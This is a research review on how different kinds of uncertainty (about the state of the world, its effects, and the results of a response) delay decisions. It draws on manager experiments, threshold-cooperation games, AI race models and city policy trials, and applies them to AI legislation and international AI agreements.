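Milliken expected two of the types of uncertainty to cause delay, and state uncertainty mostly to cause research. She also thought that effect uncertainty might be greatest when state uncertainty is lowest. In *A conversation on uncertainty in managerial and organizational cognition* (Huff, Milliken and colleagues, 2016), she gives the example of robotics, where managers may be fairly sure that a trend is real but have little idea what it means for their own company.

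### An experiment with Swedish software firms

McKelvie and colleagues tested which type of uncertainty deters managers most. They expected it to be response uncertainty, because there is little point in acting if you can't tell what your action will lead to. They got a register of 670 decision-makers from a software association and removed 67 who didn't decide on product launches or whose firms had nothing suitable to launch. Ninety of the remaining 603 completed the experiment. About three-quarters worked at firms with 50 employees or fewer, and on average they had made launch decisions for almost ten years.

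Each manager read 16 descriptions of a possible product launch and rated their willingness to go ahead on a nine-point scale. They rated every description twice as a check on consistency. The researchers told them to assume that they had enough capital and that a launch would be immediate and irreversible. Each description said whether six uncertainties were high or low and whether the launch would be small or national. The researchers varied these seven features independently to estimate how much each one affected the ratings, a method called conjoint analysis. In total, the managers gave 2,880 ratings.

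| Type | What the high-uncertainty version told the manager | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| State | Demand will fluctuate significantly | 0.124 (not significant) |
| State | Major innovations will often threaten the product | −0.194 |
| Effect | Changes in demand that affect the product are unpredictable | −0.297 |
| Effect | Innovations that affect the product are unpredictable | −0.192 |
| Response | You can't foresee whether your firm can keep the product viable by innovating | −0.356 |
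| Response | You don't know how competitors will react, or how long your advantage will last | −0.237 |

A negative coefficient means that the uncertainty made managers less willing to launch. The effects were modest. Even on a generous reading, no single uncertainty lowered the average rating by a full point out of nine. The scale of the launch mattered more than any of the uncertainties, with a coefficient of −0.640 for going national.

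The two response coefficients add up to −0.593, compared with −0.489 for effect uncertainty and −0.070 for state uncertainty. McKelvie and colleagues compared these totals with t-tests, which divide a difference by its standard error. A result beyond about 2 in either direction is rare by chance. Response uncertainty deterred managers much more than state uncertainty (t = −8.57) but only narrowly more than effect uncertainty (t = −1.70). The difference between response and effect uncertainty passes the usual 5% threshold only on a one-sided test, which excludes the possibility that effect uncertainty deters more. On a two-sided test, a gap this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

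Even this may overstate the evidence. The tests used 2,878 degrees of freedom, which treats the judgements as independent, but each manager made 32 of them. If the errors in the six estimates are unrelated, the paper's standard errors for the individual coefficients imply a t of about −3.9 for the difference between response and state uncertainty, but only −0.9 for the difference between response and effect uncertainty. A later comparison in the paper also lists different effect coefficients, −0.333 and −0.261, which sum to −0.594 and would eliminate the gap between response and effect uncertainty. So there is good evidence that response uncertainty deterred these managers more than state uncertainty did, but not that it deterred them more than effect uncertainty did.

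### What the managers were reacting to

State uncertainty came last largely because fluctuating demand didn't deter managers. For technology alone, the state coefficient (−0.194) is almost identical to the effect coefficient (−0.192) and close to the response coefficient for competitors' reactions (−0.237). Capability uncertainty is also uncertainty about a technology, so the totals are not good evidence that it hardly matters.

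The wording also fits Milliken's definitions only loosely. The state descriptions were about fast change, but telling a manager that demand will fluctuate significantly gives them information about the world. The effect descriptions were about unpredictable change, which is close to what Milliken meant by state uncertainty. McKelvie and colleagues even describe effect uncertainty at one point as "the predictability of future states". No manager was told that a particular change was certain to come but that its effect on the firm was unknown. That description would have matched the hurricane example, and it is the closest parallel to impact uncertainty in AI policy. On this reading, the experiment compared response uncertainty with unpredictability and with fast change, and it tested impact uncertainty only indirectly.

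The response descriptions have a different problem. Their low-uncertainty versions contained good news. In one, managers had tangible reasons to believe their firm could keep the product viable. In the other, they believed their advantage would last long enough to earn a return. The high-uncertainty versions removed this reassurance. Suppose a manager put the chance of success at 80% with the good news and 50% without it. Losing the good news would cut her expected revenue by more than a third, so she would be less keen to launch even if she didn't mind uncertainty. To isolate the effect of uncertainty, an experiment would have to keep the expected result the same and vary only how sure the manager could be of it.

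McKelvie and colleagues also asked managers to compare their own skills with those of others in the industry. Managers who rated themselves as more expert were less deterred by effect uncertainty, but self-rated expertise made no significant difference to how much state uncertainty deterred them. The paper doesn't report the same test for response uncertainty. It suggests that experts may try to shape the future and worry less about predicting it, or that they may be overconfident. Overconfidence seems at least as likely, since the questions measured how expert managers felt. If that is the explanation, putting more self-assured people in charge would make decisions faster but no better informed.

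Managers always preferred a small launch to a national one, and they were more willing to launch on a small scale when demand fluctuated than when it was steady. This is probably because a firm can learn about its customers from a small launch. Uncertainty about technology, by contrast, reduced the appeal of small launches more than that of national ones. Selling to a few customers reveals little about whether someone else's invention is about to make the product obsolete. This explanation would fit the case for limited releases and policy trials, since people may be more willing to act under uncertainty when acting on a small scale would reduce it.

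But McKelvie and colleagues had predicted that small launches would hold up better under every kind of uncertainty, and they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. They also interpret the numbers inconsistently. The coefficient that combines launch size with doubts about the firm's ability to innovate has the same sign as the ones for technology, yet they say those doubts hurt national launches more.

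### How much of each uncertainty managers feel

The experiment assigned managers a high or low level of each type of uncertainty, so it measured how sensitive they were to each. How much a type delays people in practice also depends on how much of it they face. Someone might be very sensitive to response uncertainty but rarely experience it.

Measuring each type of uncertainty requires a questionnaire that can separate them, and early ones did this poorly. In the survey of Navy project managers, the questions about effect uncertainty had a reliability of 0.16, or 0.25 after the researchers dropped a bad question, while a common minimum is 0.7. Ashill and Jobber developed their scales in two phases to deal with such problems, and surveyed 204 firms in New Zealand. They concluded that all three types are worth measuring because the types affect outcomes differently, which a single score for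 "uncertainty" would hide.

*Perceived Trends and Uncertainty in the Hotel Industry* (Sund, 2008) directly compared how much of each kind of uncertainty managers reported. Ten managers from a European hotel group listed 56 trends that mattered to their business, such as rising property prices and more demanding customers. A second group of 15 managers rated the importance of each trend. For the top ten, they then rated how certain they were that the trend was happening, about how it would affect their hotel and about how they should respond. On a scale where 5 is the most uncertain, the averages over 147 sets of answers were 2.0 for state uncertainty, 2.3 for effect uncertainty and 2.4 for response uncertainty.

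Effect uncertainty was higher than state uncertainty for all ten trends. Response uncertainty was higher than effect uncertainty for only six. It was equal for two and slightly lower for the other two: private hotels joining chains (2.4 against 2.5) and rising revenue per room (2.5 against 2.6). The average difference between response and effect uncertainty was still statistically significant. The three types were also correlated with each other, at between 0.53 and 0.65. Earlier studies disagree about which types are linked. Sund reports that Milliken's survey of 210 college administrators found a link between state and effect uncertainty but none between either of them and response uncertainty, while a later study by Doty and colleagues found almost the reverse.

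Sund suggests that managers first gather information about what is happening, then work out what it means for them, and finally consider what to do, so they resolve response uncertainty last. If that is right, response uncertainty may often be the type that remains when a decision is due, whether or not people are especially sensitive to it. This order is less likely to hold for AI, because each new model can bring back capability uncertainty before legislators have settled on a response to the last one.

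The hotel study can't support much more than this. Its 15 participants were a convenience sample, and they rated only trends they had already picked as important. Managers are unlikely to pick a trend they doubt is happening, so the method probably lowered state uncertainty, as Sund acknowledges. Sund also didn't ask whether the managers had put anything off.

### Companies that invested before the rules were settled

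Some evidence on real decisions comes from companies that have to invest before they know what the government will require. Power companies faced this problem under the EU's emissions trading scheme, which makes them hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A coal plant or a carbon-saving upgrade lasts for decades, and nobody knew how strict the scheme would be over that time. Gronwald and Ketterer (2009) found that permit prices were prone to sudden jumps, and they expected companies to postpone investments in cutting emissions as a result. This is the same option-value reasoning that favours waiting when a choice is irreversible.

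*Regulatory Uncertainty* (Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht, 2009) studied companies that made up 80% of the German power generation industry and found that they did not always wait to invest when regulation was uncertain. They had three motives for investing: to secure resources that would help them compete, to make better use of resources they already had, and to relieve pressure from society. The publisher's summary, *Uncertain climate regulations* (2009), adds that companies were often more likely to invest early if they expected to gain from moving before slower rivals.

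Regulatory uncertainty may still have some effect. In a later survey by the Cologne Institute for Economic Research, 9.1% of German companies said they had postponed investment because of energy policy, as did 36.2% of those with a turnover above €50 million (Clean Energy Wire, *Energy policy uncertainty delays some companies' investments in Germany*, 2017). The survey relies on companies' own explanations, and a company that dislikes a policy has a reason to blame it for delays. Still, if more than a third of large companies postponed investment, not all companies were as willing to invest as the power companies.

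The two findings are compatible. Uncertainty about the rules gives a company a reason to wait, but competitors, existing assets and public pressure can outweigh that reason. Governments can be in a similar position if rivals are setting standards first or voters are demanding action. The same uncertainty could then delay a bill one year but not the next, because these pressures had changed.

The German studies provide less evidence about which type matters. Neither the case study nor the survey separates doubts about how strict the rules will be from doubts about how they will affect profits, or about whether a cleaner plant would pay off. *The Interrelationship of Regulatory Uncertainty and Coalition Formation Within Marketing Channels* (McNeeley, 1995) separated the three types for drug regulation, using answers from 228 managers at 85 American pharmaceutical companies. The type and amount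 of uncertainty managers felt depended on which part of the business they worked in. But McNeeley related this uncertainty to whether companies worked with their suppliers and distributors on regulatory issues, not to whether they delayed anything.

### How well the findings have held up

Other researchers have cited the Swedish experiment by McKelvie and colleagues 285 times, by one count, but those citations don't show that anyone has replicated its result. Sund reviewed the field in 2015 and found only a handful of papers that had tested Milliken's three types of uncertainty or developed theory about them. He proposed that effect uncertainty delays action and that response uncertainty reduces action. His main support for the second proposal was the Swedish experiment, so his review doesn't independently confirm the experiment's result.

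The larger literature on uncertainty in business doesn't fill the gap, because most of it combines the types or divides them differently. *A Critical Review of the Environmental Uncertainty Literature Since 1987* (McIver, Shimizu and Kim, 2009) covers 77 empirical studies published after Milliken's paper. Of these, 34 measured uncertainty as a single quantity, and another 19 measured only one subcategory, such as uncertainty about technology. One exception, which Sund describes, is a 1999 study by Miller and Shamsie, who found that firms with high effect uncertainty had less varied product lines. They inferred uncertainty from business data rather than asking managers about it, so their result suggests that effect uncertainty matters outside a hypothetical exercise, but it doesn't show whether it matters more than response uncertainty.

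Researchers have studied public managers even less. The Navy project managers were public employees, so there is some evidence that officials can tell the three types apart. Voges, Priem and colleagues (2003), in *A taxonomy of the uncertainty sources perceived by public sector managers*, asked officials in Hong Kong to list what made their organisations' environment uncertain and to sort the answers into groups. The groups differed from those researchers had found among private managers. *Perceived environmental uncertainty in public organizations*, a study of 48 UK local government departments, notes that there is very little evidence on how much uncertainty public managers perceive. Neither study varied the three types to see which made officials hold back.

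### From managers to legislators

Anyone who wants to use the Swedish experiment to explain why AI legislation is slow has to rely on something like this argument:

1. The experiment measured how people react to capability, impact and response uncertainty.
2. The 90 managers who took part are typical of those the researchers approached.
3. Managers' ratings of imaginary launches reflect what they would do with real ones.
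4. Legislators considering a rule react to uncertainty in the same way as managers considering a launch.
5. A legislature decides as one person would.
6. Therefore, response uncertainty delays AI legislation more than capability or impact uncertainty does.

The wording of the descriptions already weakens premise 1 of the argument. The experiment covered uncertainty about what an action would achieve, which is the more important half of response uncertainty for Congress because it has several bills to choose from. It covered impact uncertainty much less. Even if the rest of the argument is right, it can show at most that response uncertainty deters legislators more than fast technological change does.

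The low response rate probably doesn't change which types of uncertainty matter most. Only 15% of the managers took part, but they resembled the rest in their firms' age, size and sales, and late respondents resembled early ones. These checks can't show whether the 513 who didn't finish had a different attitude to uncertainty. But every participant rated all the types, so if bolder managers were more likely to take part, all the coefficients would shrink and their order wouldn't necessarily change. The order would be wrong only if the missing managers minded different types of uncertainty, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

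Hypothetical choices are a bigger concern, because a manager who rates an imaginary launch loses nothing by being wrong. But McKelvie and colleagues cite research in which people's answers in such exercises reflected how they make decisions. They also asked the managers afterwards how important each uncertainty was, and the answers matched the weights inferred from the ratings. This suggests that the managers understood their own reasoning, but both measures come from the same hypothetical exercise.

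More importantly, the managers couldn't choose to wait. They only rated their willingness to launch immediately, so a low rating could mean that they would launch next year, look for more information first or drop the product. The experiment therefore measured reluctance, which may not lead to delay. It also made every launch irreversible, which gives people more reason to hesitate. A legislator who can attach an expiry date to a law may worry less about what it will achieve.

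The argument is weakest in premise 4, which compares legislators with managers. Some of the differences between them are matters of temperament. Theory predicts that entrepreneurs have an unusual attitude to uncertainty, though *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2016) describes the evidence as mixed. A bolder or more timid person might still rank the three types of uncertainty in the same order, so a difference in temperament alone wouldn't undermine the conclusion.

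The difference in goals could matter. A manager launches a product to make a profit, and if she does nothing she usually just misses out on it. A legislator considers an AI rule because doing nothing may be dangerous. Uncertainty about demand makes a launch less attractive. But uncertainty about whether a model can break into a power network may make a testing rule more attractive to a legislator who would otherwise be sure that the model can't, and it makes the rule less attractive to one who would otherwise be sure that the model can. So capability and impact uncertainty can push a legislator in either direction. In the experiment, uncertainty was always compared with a fairly normal or favourable situation, so it could only make managers less willing to act.

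Response uncertainty is more similar in the two cases, because not knowing whether an action will work is a reason to doubt it whether the aim is to make money or prevent harm. Doubts about a rule's effects almost always count against the rule, while doubts about the danger sometimes count in its favour. This gives the conclusion some support that doesn't depend on the Swedish numbers. But a legislator who fears a catastrophe may still prefer a doubtful remedy to none. Huff and colleagues discuss the psychological finding that people tend to avoid risk when a choice is presented in terms of gains and to accept it when the same choice is presented in terms of losses. A product launch is naturally presented in terms of gains, while a safety rule can be presented in terms of either.

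Finally, many people make a legislature's decisions, whereas McKelvie and colleagues chose small firms because one person usually makes the launch decision there. The drug companies McNeeley studied show that even colleagues in the same business can be uncertain about different things, and members of Congress have less in common than those colleagues do.

The uncertainty that deters legislators most on average may not be the one that decides the vote. Suppose a bill needs 60 votes out of 100. 45 members support it and 25 never will. Another 20 would vote yes if they knew that models had a dangerous capability, and the last 10 would vote yes if they knew that the rule would work. Capability uncertainty lowers each of the 20 members' willingness to support the bill by 2 points on a nine-point scale, and response uncertainty lowers that of each of the 10 by 6 points. Averaged over all 100 members,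 response uncertainty has the larger effect, 0.6 points compared with 0.4, so an experiment like the Swedish one would rank it first. But proof that the rule works would bring the bill only to 55 votes, while proof of the capability would bring it to 65 and pass it.

Some members' doubts also matter more than others'. Milliken points out that in a hierarchy not everyone has an equal chance to express doubts, so a group can seem to agree that it understands the situation when it doesn't. In Congress, a committee chair who is unsure what a bill would achieve can keep it from reaching a vote, even if most of the chamber doesn't share that doubt.

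## Evidence from negotiation experiments: how bad the danger is, or where it begins

The Swedish managers each decided alone, but limits on frontier AI may depend on agreements between governments or companies. Uncertainty that wouldn't stop any of them from acting alone can still stop them from acting together. Economists study this problem with games in which a group has to pay to avert a shared disaster. These games also test impact uncertainty directly, which the Swedish experiment didn't do.

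Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten. They had climate change in mind but didn't tell the students. Each student got €11 to buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Each student also had €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so nobody could end up owing money.

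Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. The students played once for real, after five practice rounds with other groups.

The game had four versions, with ten groups in each. In the basic version, the students knew both the loss and the threshold. In the other three, the loss was uncertain (anywhere from €10 to €20), the threshold was uncertain (anywhere from 100 to 200 chips), or both were. All values in these ranges were equally likely, and a computerised wheel picked one after the students had bought their chips.

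| What was uncertain | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average chips bought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided disaster |
| The loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 groups avoided disaster |
| The threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | Disaster certain for 9 groups, 93% likely for 1 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | Disaster certain for 7 groups, 80–91% likely for 3 |

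Uncertainty about the loss made no significant difference to how many chips the groups bought. Uncertainty about the threshold roughly halved the number, even though students who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than those who did. When the threshold was known, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and in each of the two groups that failed, a single student fell far short. When it was unknown, about four in five bought fewer than they had pledged. Most of these students said they had made their pledges to encourage others to contribute.

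### Why a known threshold makes contributing worthwhile

Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine students each buy 15. The tenth can buy 15 for €6 and get €0.75 back from them, for a net cost of €5.25. If she buys none, the group falls short and she loses €15, so she is €9.75 better off contributing.

If nobody else buys any chips, she can't reach 150 alone. Each chip would cost her at least €0.10 and pay her €0.05, so she should buy none. The game therefore has two equilibria, outcomes in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. In one, everyone buys 15 chips, and in the other, nobody buys any. Each student is €16.50 better off when everyone buys 15, so they only need to trust each other to contribute. Economists call this a coordination game, and talking beforehand helps people reach the better outcome.

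Uncertainty about the loss doesn't change this, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, is more than the €5.25 she would save by not contributing. Learning the exact loss would therefore have no value to her.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. Including the €0.05 that every chip pays, an expensive chip gives its buyer €0.20 for €1. But it gives the group €2, so the group does best if it buys all 200. If everyone had bought 20, any one student could gain €8 by leaving the ten expensive chips to the others. The cheap chips alone would bring the group only to 100, where disaster is still certain, so a selfish student wouldn't buy those either. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone has a reason to free-ride even though everyone would be better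 off if nobody did.

Someone who controlled all ten accounts would still buy 200 chips, 50 more than if she knew the threshold was 150. Uncertainty about the threshold is harmful in this experiment because each member can leave the buying to others. Governments that negotiate with each other are more like the students, but a legislature that can bind every company in its country is more like the person with ten accounts, so the experiment doesn't give it much reason to wait.

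### How much uncertainty is too much

The same reasoning shows how precisely the students need to know the threshold. If the possible values span *w* chips, a student who drops one expensive chip saves €0.95 on balance and raises the chance of disaster by 1/*w*, at an average cost to her of €15/*w*. Contributing is therefore worthwhile, if the others do their share, as long as:

*w* ≤ *X* / (*k* − *b*) = 15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8

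*X* is the loss, *k* is the price of an expensive chip, and *b* is the amount a buyer receives for each chip. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with five ranges centred on 150 and ten groups per range.

| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
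|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid disaster still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. In the third row, no group avoided disaster, although the range was only ten chips wider. The figures in the first and last rows match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups, and only the middle three rows are new evidence. Those three rows fit the prediction well.

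The formula also qualifies the earlier finding that uncertainty about the loss is harmless. With a larger loss, full contributions can remain an equilibrium over a wider range of possible thresholds. If disaster cost each student €95 instead of €15, full contributions would be an equilibrium even with a range of 100 to 200. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the loss only between €10 and €20, and every loss between those amounts leads to the same choice. When negotiators don't know whether a disaster would set their countries back or end them, the size of the loss could determine whether they cooperate.

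Like the Swedish managers, the students couldn't postpone their decision, so the experiments don't show how long threshold uncertainty would delay an agreement.

### Unknown odds and early warnings

Barrett and Dannenberg's students knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (2014), Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues also tested a version in which nobody knew the odds. They gave 180 students €40 each, put them in groups of six and had them play ten rounds. In each round a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund ended below the threshold, everyone lost 90% of the money they had left.

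Groups that knew the threshold was €120 contributed €121 on average, and all of them reached it. When the threshold was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from zero to €240, the average was €101. In the third version, a student in another room had decided how likely each threshold was, without knowing what the probabilities were for, and the average fell to €83.

The drop from €121 to €101 isn't clearly a failure to cooperate. The more the students pay in this game, the less they have left to protect, so a group that wanted to maximise its expected earnings would have contributed €100. The further drop to €83 looks more like a failure, but each version had only ten groups. Given the spread of the results, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the second and third versions about 13% of the time.

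When the threshold was uncertain, groups' first-round contributions predicted their later contributions well, with correlations of 0.72 when the odds were known and 0.78 when they weren't. The targets they proposed were less informative, especially when the odds were unknown. A payment costs something, so it is better evidence that a student means to cooperate. Students also seem to have watched each other closely. When the odds were unknown, 40% said they had contributed less than planned because others had contributed little, compared with 3% when the threshold was known.

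Scientists may be able to narrow down a threshold as people get closer to it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) used a similar ten-round game with 240 people in Australia. Some groups started with a threshold anywhere from $0 to $240, then received an unexpected warning after the fifth round that narrowed the range to either $84–156 or $108–132.

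| What groups knew about the threshold | Average contribution | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 | $101 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The wide warning didn't help. The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the last five rounds, but the rise in the chance of avoiding disaster, from 42% to 61%, wasn't statistically significant. Groups that got the narrow warning could have made themselves completely safe by paying $22 each, but only two of the ten reached the required total of $132. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left them with an even chance of disaster.

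Threshold uncertainty did less damage in both ten-round games than in Barrett and Dannenberg's single-round game, where the chance of avoiding disaster was close to zero. Players may find it easier to trust others when they can see what they have paid, though the games also differ in other ways. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

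Finding the threshold can create a free-rider problem of its own. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) models a game in which people can pay to learn the threshold before deciding whether to contribute. More groups avoid disaster when this information costs a tenth as much as contributing, but fewer do when it costs as much. Sharing the information helps groups cooperate at lower levels of risk. But when the risk is low, people who pay for it earn less than those who wait for someone else to pay. A country that funds research into where AI becomes dangerous could be in the same position, because its rivals would benefit too.

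### Which kind of uncertainty a threshold involves

In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, uncertainty about the threshold is response uncertainty, because it concerns what a given amount of action would achieve. It may look like impact uncertainty because the threshold is a fact about the world. But everyone knew that disaster was certain if they did nothing, and when only the threshold was uncertain, they also knew that the disaster would cost them €15 each. They didn't know whether 120 or 160 chips would be enough to prevent it. When only the loss was uncertain, they knew what 150 chips would achieve but not how bad the disaster would be, which is impact uncertainty.

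The experiment therefore compared the two and found that response uncertainty was the harmful kind. This agrees with the Swedish experiment, but the reason is different. The managers may have hesitated because they were less confident that a launch would work, whereas the students knew that more chips would help but no longer had a selfish reason to buy them.

With AI, the threshold would probably be a level of capability, and uncertainty about it could be of any kind. We may not know how capable a model must be to cause a catastrophe (impact uncertainty) or whether the next model will reach that level (capability uncertainty). If the proposed policy is a cap on capability, not knowing the threshold also creates response uncertainty, because nobody can say how low the cap should be. Model evaluations alone therefore can't locate the threshold.

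### From poker chips to AI agreements

Some features of the games match AI development. A catastrophe could hurt everyone no matter who caused it, each developer gives something up by holding back, and nobody knows where the danger begins.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. The heads of several other US companies soon supported the idea (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). The same month, the US and China agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November, Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions, but neither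 side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The experiments suggest that statements like these are weak evidence of what countries will do. Students who didn't know the threshold made ambitious proposals and mostly broke their pledges. An early step for which a country or company has to give something up would be better evidence.

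But AI differs from the games in ways that affect the conclusion. The students contributed chips or money, which anyone can count. Restraint in AI has no agreed unit. Computing power, test scores and spending on safety research each measure only part of it, and a company can keep its best models to itself. The students could also make up for each other's shortfalls, and a third of those who knew both the threshold and the loss said they had bought chips partly to make up for others or to be safe. If danger depends on the most capable model in the world, restraint by everyone else can't make up for one developer that goes too far.

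Rivalry matters more, because AI companies and countries compete for a lead, whereas a student loses nothing when another student gets richer. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that both know exactly where the danger begins. It begins at a safety threshold that rises steadily as research progresses, and each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology. While the leading firm is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at rate *β*.

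Even though the threshold is known, the firms may race past it. The outcome depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, which summarises how likely disaster is if both firms race. If the threshold rises at a speed *g*, as a share of the firms' top speed, two cutoffs matter:

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, they are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is below 0.5, firms that start together at the threshold can't sustain an agreement to stay there, because either would gain by racing. Between 0.5 and 1, both can race or both can stay at the threshold, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 1, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

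In this model, whether firms cooperate depends on how dangerous it is to cross the threshold. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about countries. If two rival countries both consider a catastrophe bad enough, they prefer a mutual pause and need only trust each other, but if they fear the other's lead more, they race. Impact uncertainty could therefore block an AI agreement even if everyone knew where the danger began. Barrett and Dannenberg's results alone wouldn't suggest this.

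Uncertainty about what rivals are doing could have the same effect. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's models only after a delay. At intermediate levels of risk, these firms can keep to the threshold only if the delay is short, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) likewise argues that an agreement between countries is more stable if they can detect a breach before the cheating country is likely to win. Inspections would address this problem better than research into where the danger begins.

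Finally, negotiators would have to choose the limits in an AI agreement, as companies do when they set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. An agreed number can still help people coordinate. When students knew that the threshold and the loss were certain, 83% proposed exactly 150 chips. But under the game's rules, each of them lost €15 if they fell short, while nothing happens automatically to a developer that crosses a negotiated limit.

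The negotiators would therefore need to create a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that don't join. If losing that trade costs a country more than it gains by free-riding, it will want to join as long as others do, even if nobody knows how much damage the ozone layer can take. An AI agreement could restrict access to advanced computer chips in the same way, but the countries that control the supply would have to agree to it first.

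## When uncertainty is the stated reason but not the cause

Barrett and Dannenberg controlled what the students in their games knew, so they could tell when missing information changed behaviour. Nobody has that control over what officials know. An official who says she is waiting for evidence may really lack the staff to act on it, or fear being blamed if things go wrong. More information wouldn't necessarily help with either. One way to find out how often this happens is to see what governments do once they have the evidence.

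### What cities did with their own experiments

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes in how they communicate with the public. In one trial, a city sent some people its usual letter about unpaid traffic fines and others a simpler version, then compared how many paid. On average, the tested messages raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from about 15% to 17%.

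The cities were unusually well placed to use the results. The changes were cheap, and the cities had dealt with legal and political objections before each trial began. Each city got a short report afterwards. Of 15 staff contacts who said years later that they remembered the results, 14 recalled them correctly.

A trial like this removes much of the response uncertainty, because it measures a message's effect on the city's own residents. Yet cities later used the tested message in only 20 of the 73 cases (27%). DellaVigna and colleagues had also asked 118 people, mostly researchers and staff of similar units, to predict the results.

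| Type of trial | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Message had no effect or a negative one | 11% | 25% (4 of 16) |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 23% | 25% (6 of 24) |
| Positive and significant effect | 47% | 30% (10 of 33) |
| City had not sent such a message before | 30% | 12% (6 of 52) |
| Trial changed an existing message | 41% | 67% (14 of 21) |

The forecasters predicted an overall rate of 32%, which was close, but they were wrong about the reasons. They expected the strength of the evidence to matter much more than it did, and the difference between new and existing messages to be much smaller than it was.

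DellaVigna and colleagues attribute that difference mainly to organisational inertia. If a city already mails a yearly reminder, whoever sends it only has to change the words. If the city first sent the letter for the trial, somebody has to arrange to send it again. Cities that didn't adopt a new message sent nothing at all, rather than a version they preferred.

The gap between new and existing messages was nearly the same for online messages as for paper ones. Because emails cost almost nothing to send, this rules out the cost of materials, such as postage for a new letter that isn't in next year's budget, as the explanation. A shortage of staff time could still produce the same pattern. The gap also remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city, so it doesn't just reflect better-run cities. It could still partly reflect better-run departments, because those that already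 sent messages were more likely to post forms online.

The researchers then asked officials what would help them adopt a successful message. Officials answered for 25 trials in which their city had not used a promising result, and 45 officials elsewhere also answered. Both groups said it would help most if decision-makers made adoption a priority, and rated reminders and stronger evidence as least helpful.

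Evidence may still matter when inertia is not an obstacle. Among trials that changed an existing message, cities adopted 45% of those without a significant positive result and 90% of those with one. With only 21 trials, these percentages must mean 5 of 11 and 9 of 10, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. Subtracting these trials from the totals implies that cities kept only one of the 23 new messages that had clearly worked. Response uncertainty and inertia may therefore have blocked adoption together, so that removing the uncertainty alone achieved little.

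A legislature that must set up a body to test AI models is in a similar position to a city with a new letter, while an agency that already tests them has less to arrange. The comparison is loose, because an AI law also has opponents and these letters had almost none.

### When evidence did change policy

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports a more encouraging result from Brazil. The sample was 1,818 newly elected and re-elected mayors at a 2016 convention. The researchers invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute session on sending taxpayers reminder letters, and about 38% of those invited came. An instructor showed them a template and presented research on how much such letters increase tax payments.

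Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. In the uninvited group, 32% used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could plausibly be from zero to about 21 points. Inviting mayors raised the share by only about 4 points because most of those invited didn't attend. Tax officials' answers gave almost the same estimate as mayors' answers, which makes it less likely that mayors were telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

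In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues let 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, trade lottery tickets for the results of a study on early childhood programmes. The prize was a trip to the United States, and on average the officials gave up tickets worth about $36. Most then moved their estimates towards the study's result, though about a quarter didn't change them. Officials whose opinion of the programmes improved also offered more for advice on how to run one.

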